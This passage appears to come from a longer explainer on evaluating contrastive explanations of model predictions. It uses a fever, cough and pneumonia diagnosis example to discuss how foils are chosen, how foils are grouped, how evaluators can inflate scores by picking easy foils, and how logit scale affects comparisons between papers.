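If we add the same three questions about pneumonia but still allow only one number per symptom, no attribution can give all six correct answers. The best compromise by squared error is 1.5, 1 and −0.5, the same as the average column, and it gets all six answers wrong. The paper recommends reporting the error that remains even for the best explanation, because a large error shows that the permitted kind of explanation is inadequate. In this example, an attribution needs separate numbers for each foil.

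The drawback of fixing the contrast is that evaluators can then call an explanation faithful only relative to a stated contrast, so they cannot give a company a simple certificate for its product.

### Too many foils

The diagnosis model has two foils, but a language model that writes a paragraph could have written countless other paragraphs, and each one is a possible foil. An evaluator can't test them all, so has to group them.

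Yin and Neubig grouped foils by the evidence that separates them from the fact. They took common words as facts and the 10,000 most frequent words in GPT-2's vocabulary as foils. For each pair, they explained the model's preference in each of 500 sentences, then grouped foils with similar explanations. One group for the fact "he" contained "she", "her" and "hers", while one for "man" consisted mostly of inanimate things, such as "ship" and "glass". An evaluator could test one or two foils from each group. However, the groups come from gradient attributions, so using them to evaluate a gradient method would partly assume that the method works.

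Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, also want explanations to say why the model rejected every alternative, but they rule out whole groups one after another. A medical model might first explain why it preferred viral diseases to bacterial ones, then why it chose one virus over the others. At each step they measure the weight of evidence, which is how far a piece of evidence shifts the log-odds:

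log-odds of P over Q with the evidence = log-odds without it + weight of the evidence

For a softmax classifier, the left side is the margin of P over Q. In the diagnosis example, such an explanation could use the fever to rule out a cold and then the cough to rule out pneumonia. In interviews with ten machine-learning practitioners, most could use a tool built on this idea, though some struggled with prior log-odds. Someone also has to choose the groups of alternatives and their order, and a reason that rules out a group may not rule out each of its members.

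For whole responses, the evaluator can define the foils by a rule, such as "any response that contradicts the original", as Luss and colleagues did in CELL. This is practical, but the scoring function that applies the rule determines the contrast. If it scores a change of tone as a contradiction, the evaluation will test whether the explanation is faithful about the response's tone.

### Easy foils

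An evaluator could raise the worst-case score for "fever" from 0 to 3 by leaving pneumonia off the list of foils. Removing a foil can never lower a worst-case score, so evaluators who want a good score have an incentive to keep the list short.

The *Dead Salmons* paper concedes that its approach doesn't stop researchers from choosing questions that favour a particular explanation, and requires only that they report the choice. It adds that narrowing the questions cannot single out one explanation, because any explanation that answers all of them perfectly will also answer the smaller set perfectly, and others may too. With cold as the only foil, "fever" and "fever and cough" both lower the margin by 3, so the test can't distinguish them. Reporting how many rival explanations would also have passed shows when a test was easy.

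A fixed rule for choosing foils gives more protection than disclosure alone. Evaluators could publish the list of foils before they see any explanation and always include the model's most frequent confusions. This means extra work for honest researchers. The list can also leave out an unusual foil that turns out to matter, unless researchers can add foils later and label them as additions.

### Comparing results between papers

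If every paper picks its own foils, it may be hard to tell which explanation method is best, but many published scores are already less comparable than they look. Joshi and colleagues point out that papers use words such as "mechanism" and "circuit" for different quantities, which makes their results hard to compare. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models, they found that about half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, often because a paper described the effect of one kind of intervention in words that suggested something more general. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and do not conclude that the findings are unreliable.

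Stating the contrast reveals such differences rather than causing them, so some apparent rankings of methods will disappear. A shared benchmark with a fixed list of foils and comparison inputs would make results comparable again. But it would also reward methods designed for those foils, and the list might omit foils that doctors or loan applicants care about.

Margins also depend on the scale of a model's logits. If we double every logit in the diagnosis model, its diagnoses stay the same, but every effect in the table doubles. Comparisons between models therefore need a measure that does not depend on scale, such as the share of the original lead that disappears. Removing the fever takes away 3 ÷ 2, or 150%, of flu's lead over cold in both versions. Such shares become unstable when the original lead is close to zero, so an evaluator would have to exclude near-ties.

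### Foils that only strange inputs can reach

Sometimes a model gives the foil only for inputs that could never occur. Formal methods can run into this problem because the definitions in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* let a feature take any value in its range. A change that reverses a diagnosis might describe an impossible patient, such as a pregnant man. The paper cites extensions that add constraints on which inputs are possible, but someone has to write those constraints or extract them from data.

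An ordinary input, such as a patient without a cough, can often show how much a reason adds to the output's lead over the foil, even if the output doesn't change to the foil. But a smaller lead is weaker evidence than a changed output, because it doesn't show that the reason was enough to decide the output.

Searching every possible alternative doesn't solve the problem either. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva note that finding all the closest inputs with a different output takes a lot of computation, and may be infeasible when features can take infinitely many values. Where every suitable comparison input is unnatural or takes too much computation to find, the evaluator should enter "not tested" in the table. Any worst-case score must then be reported with the number of foils it leaves out, because the worst result may be among them.
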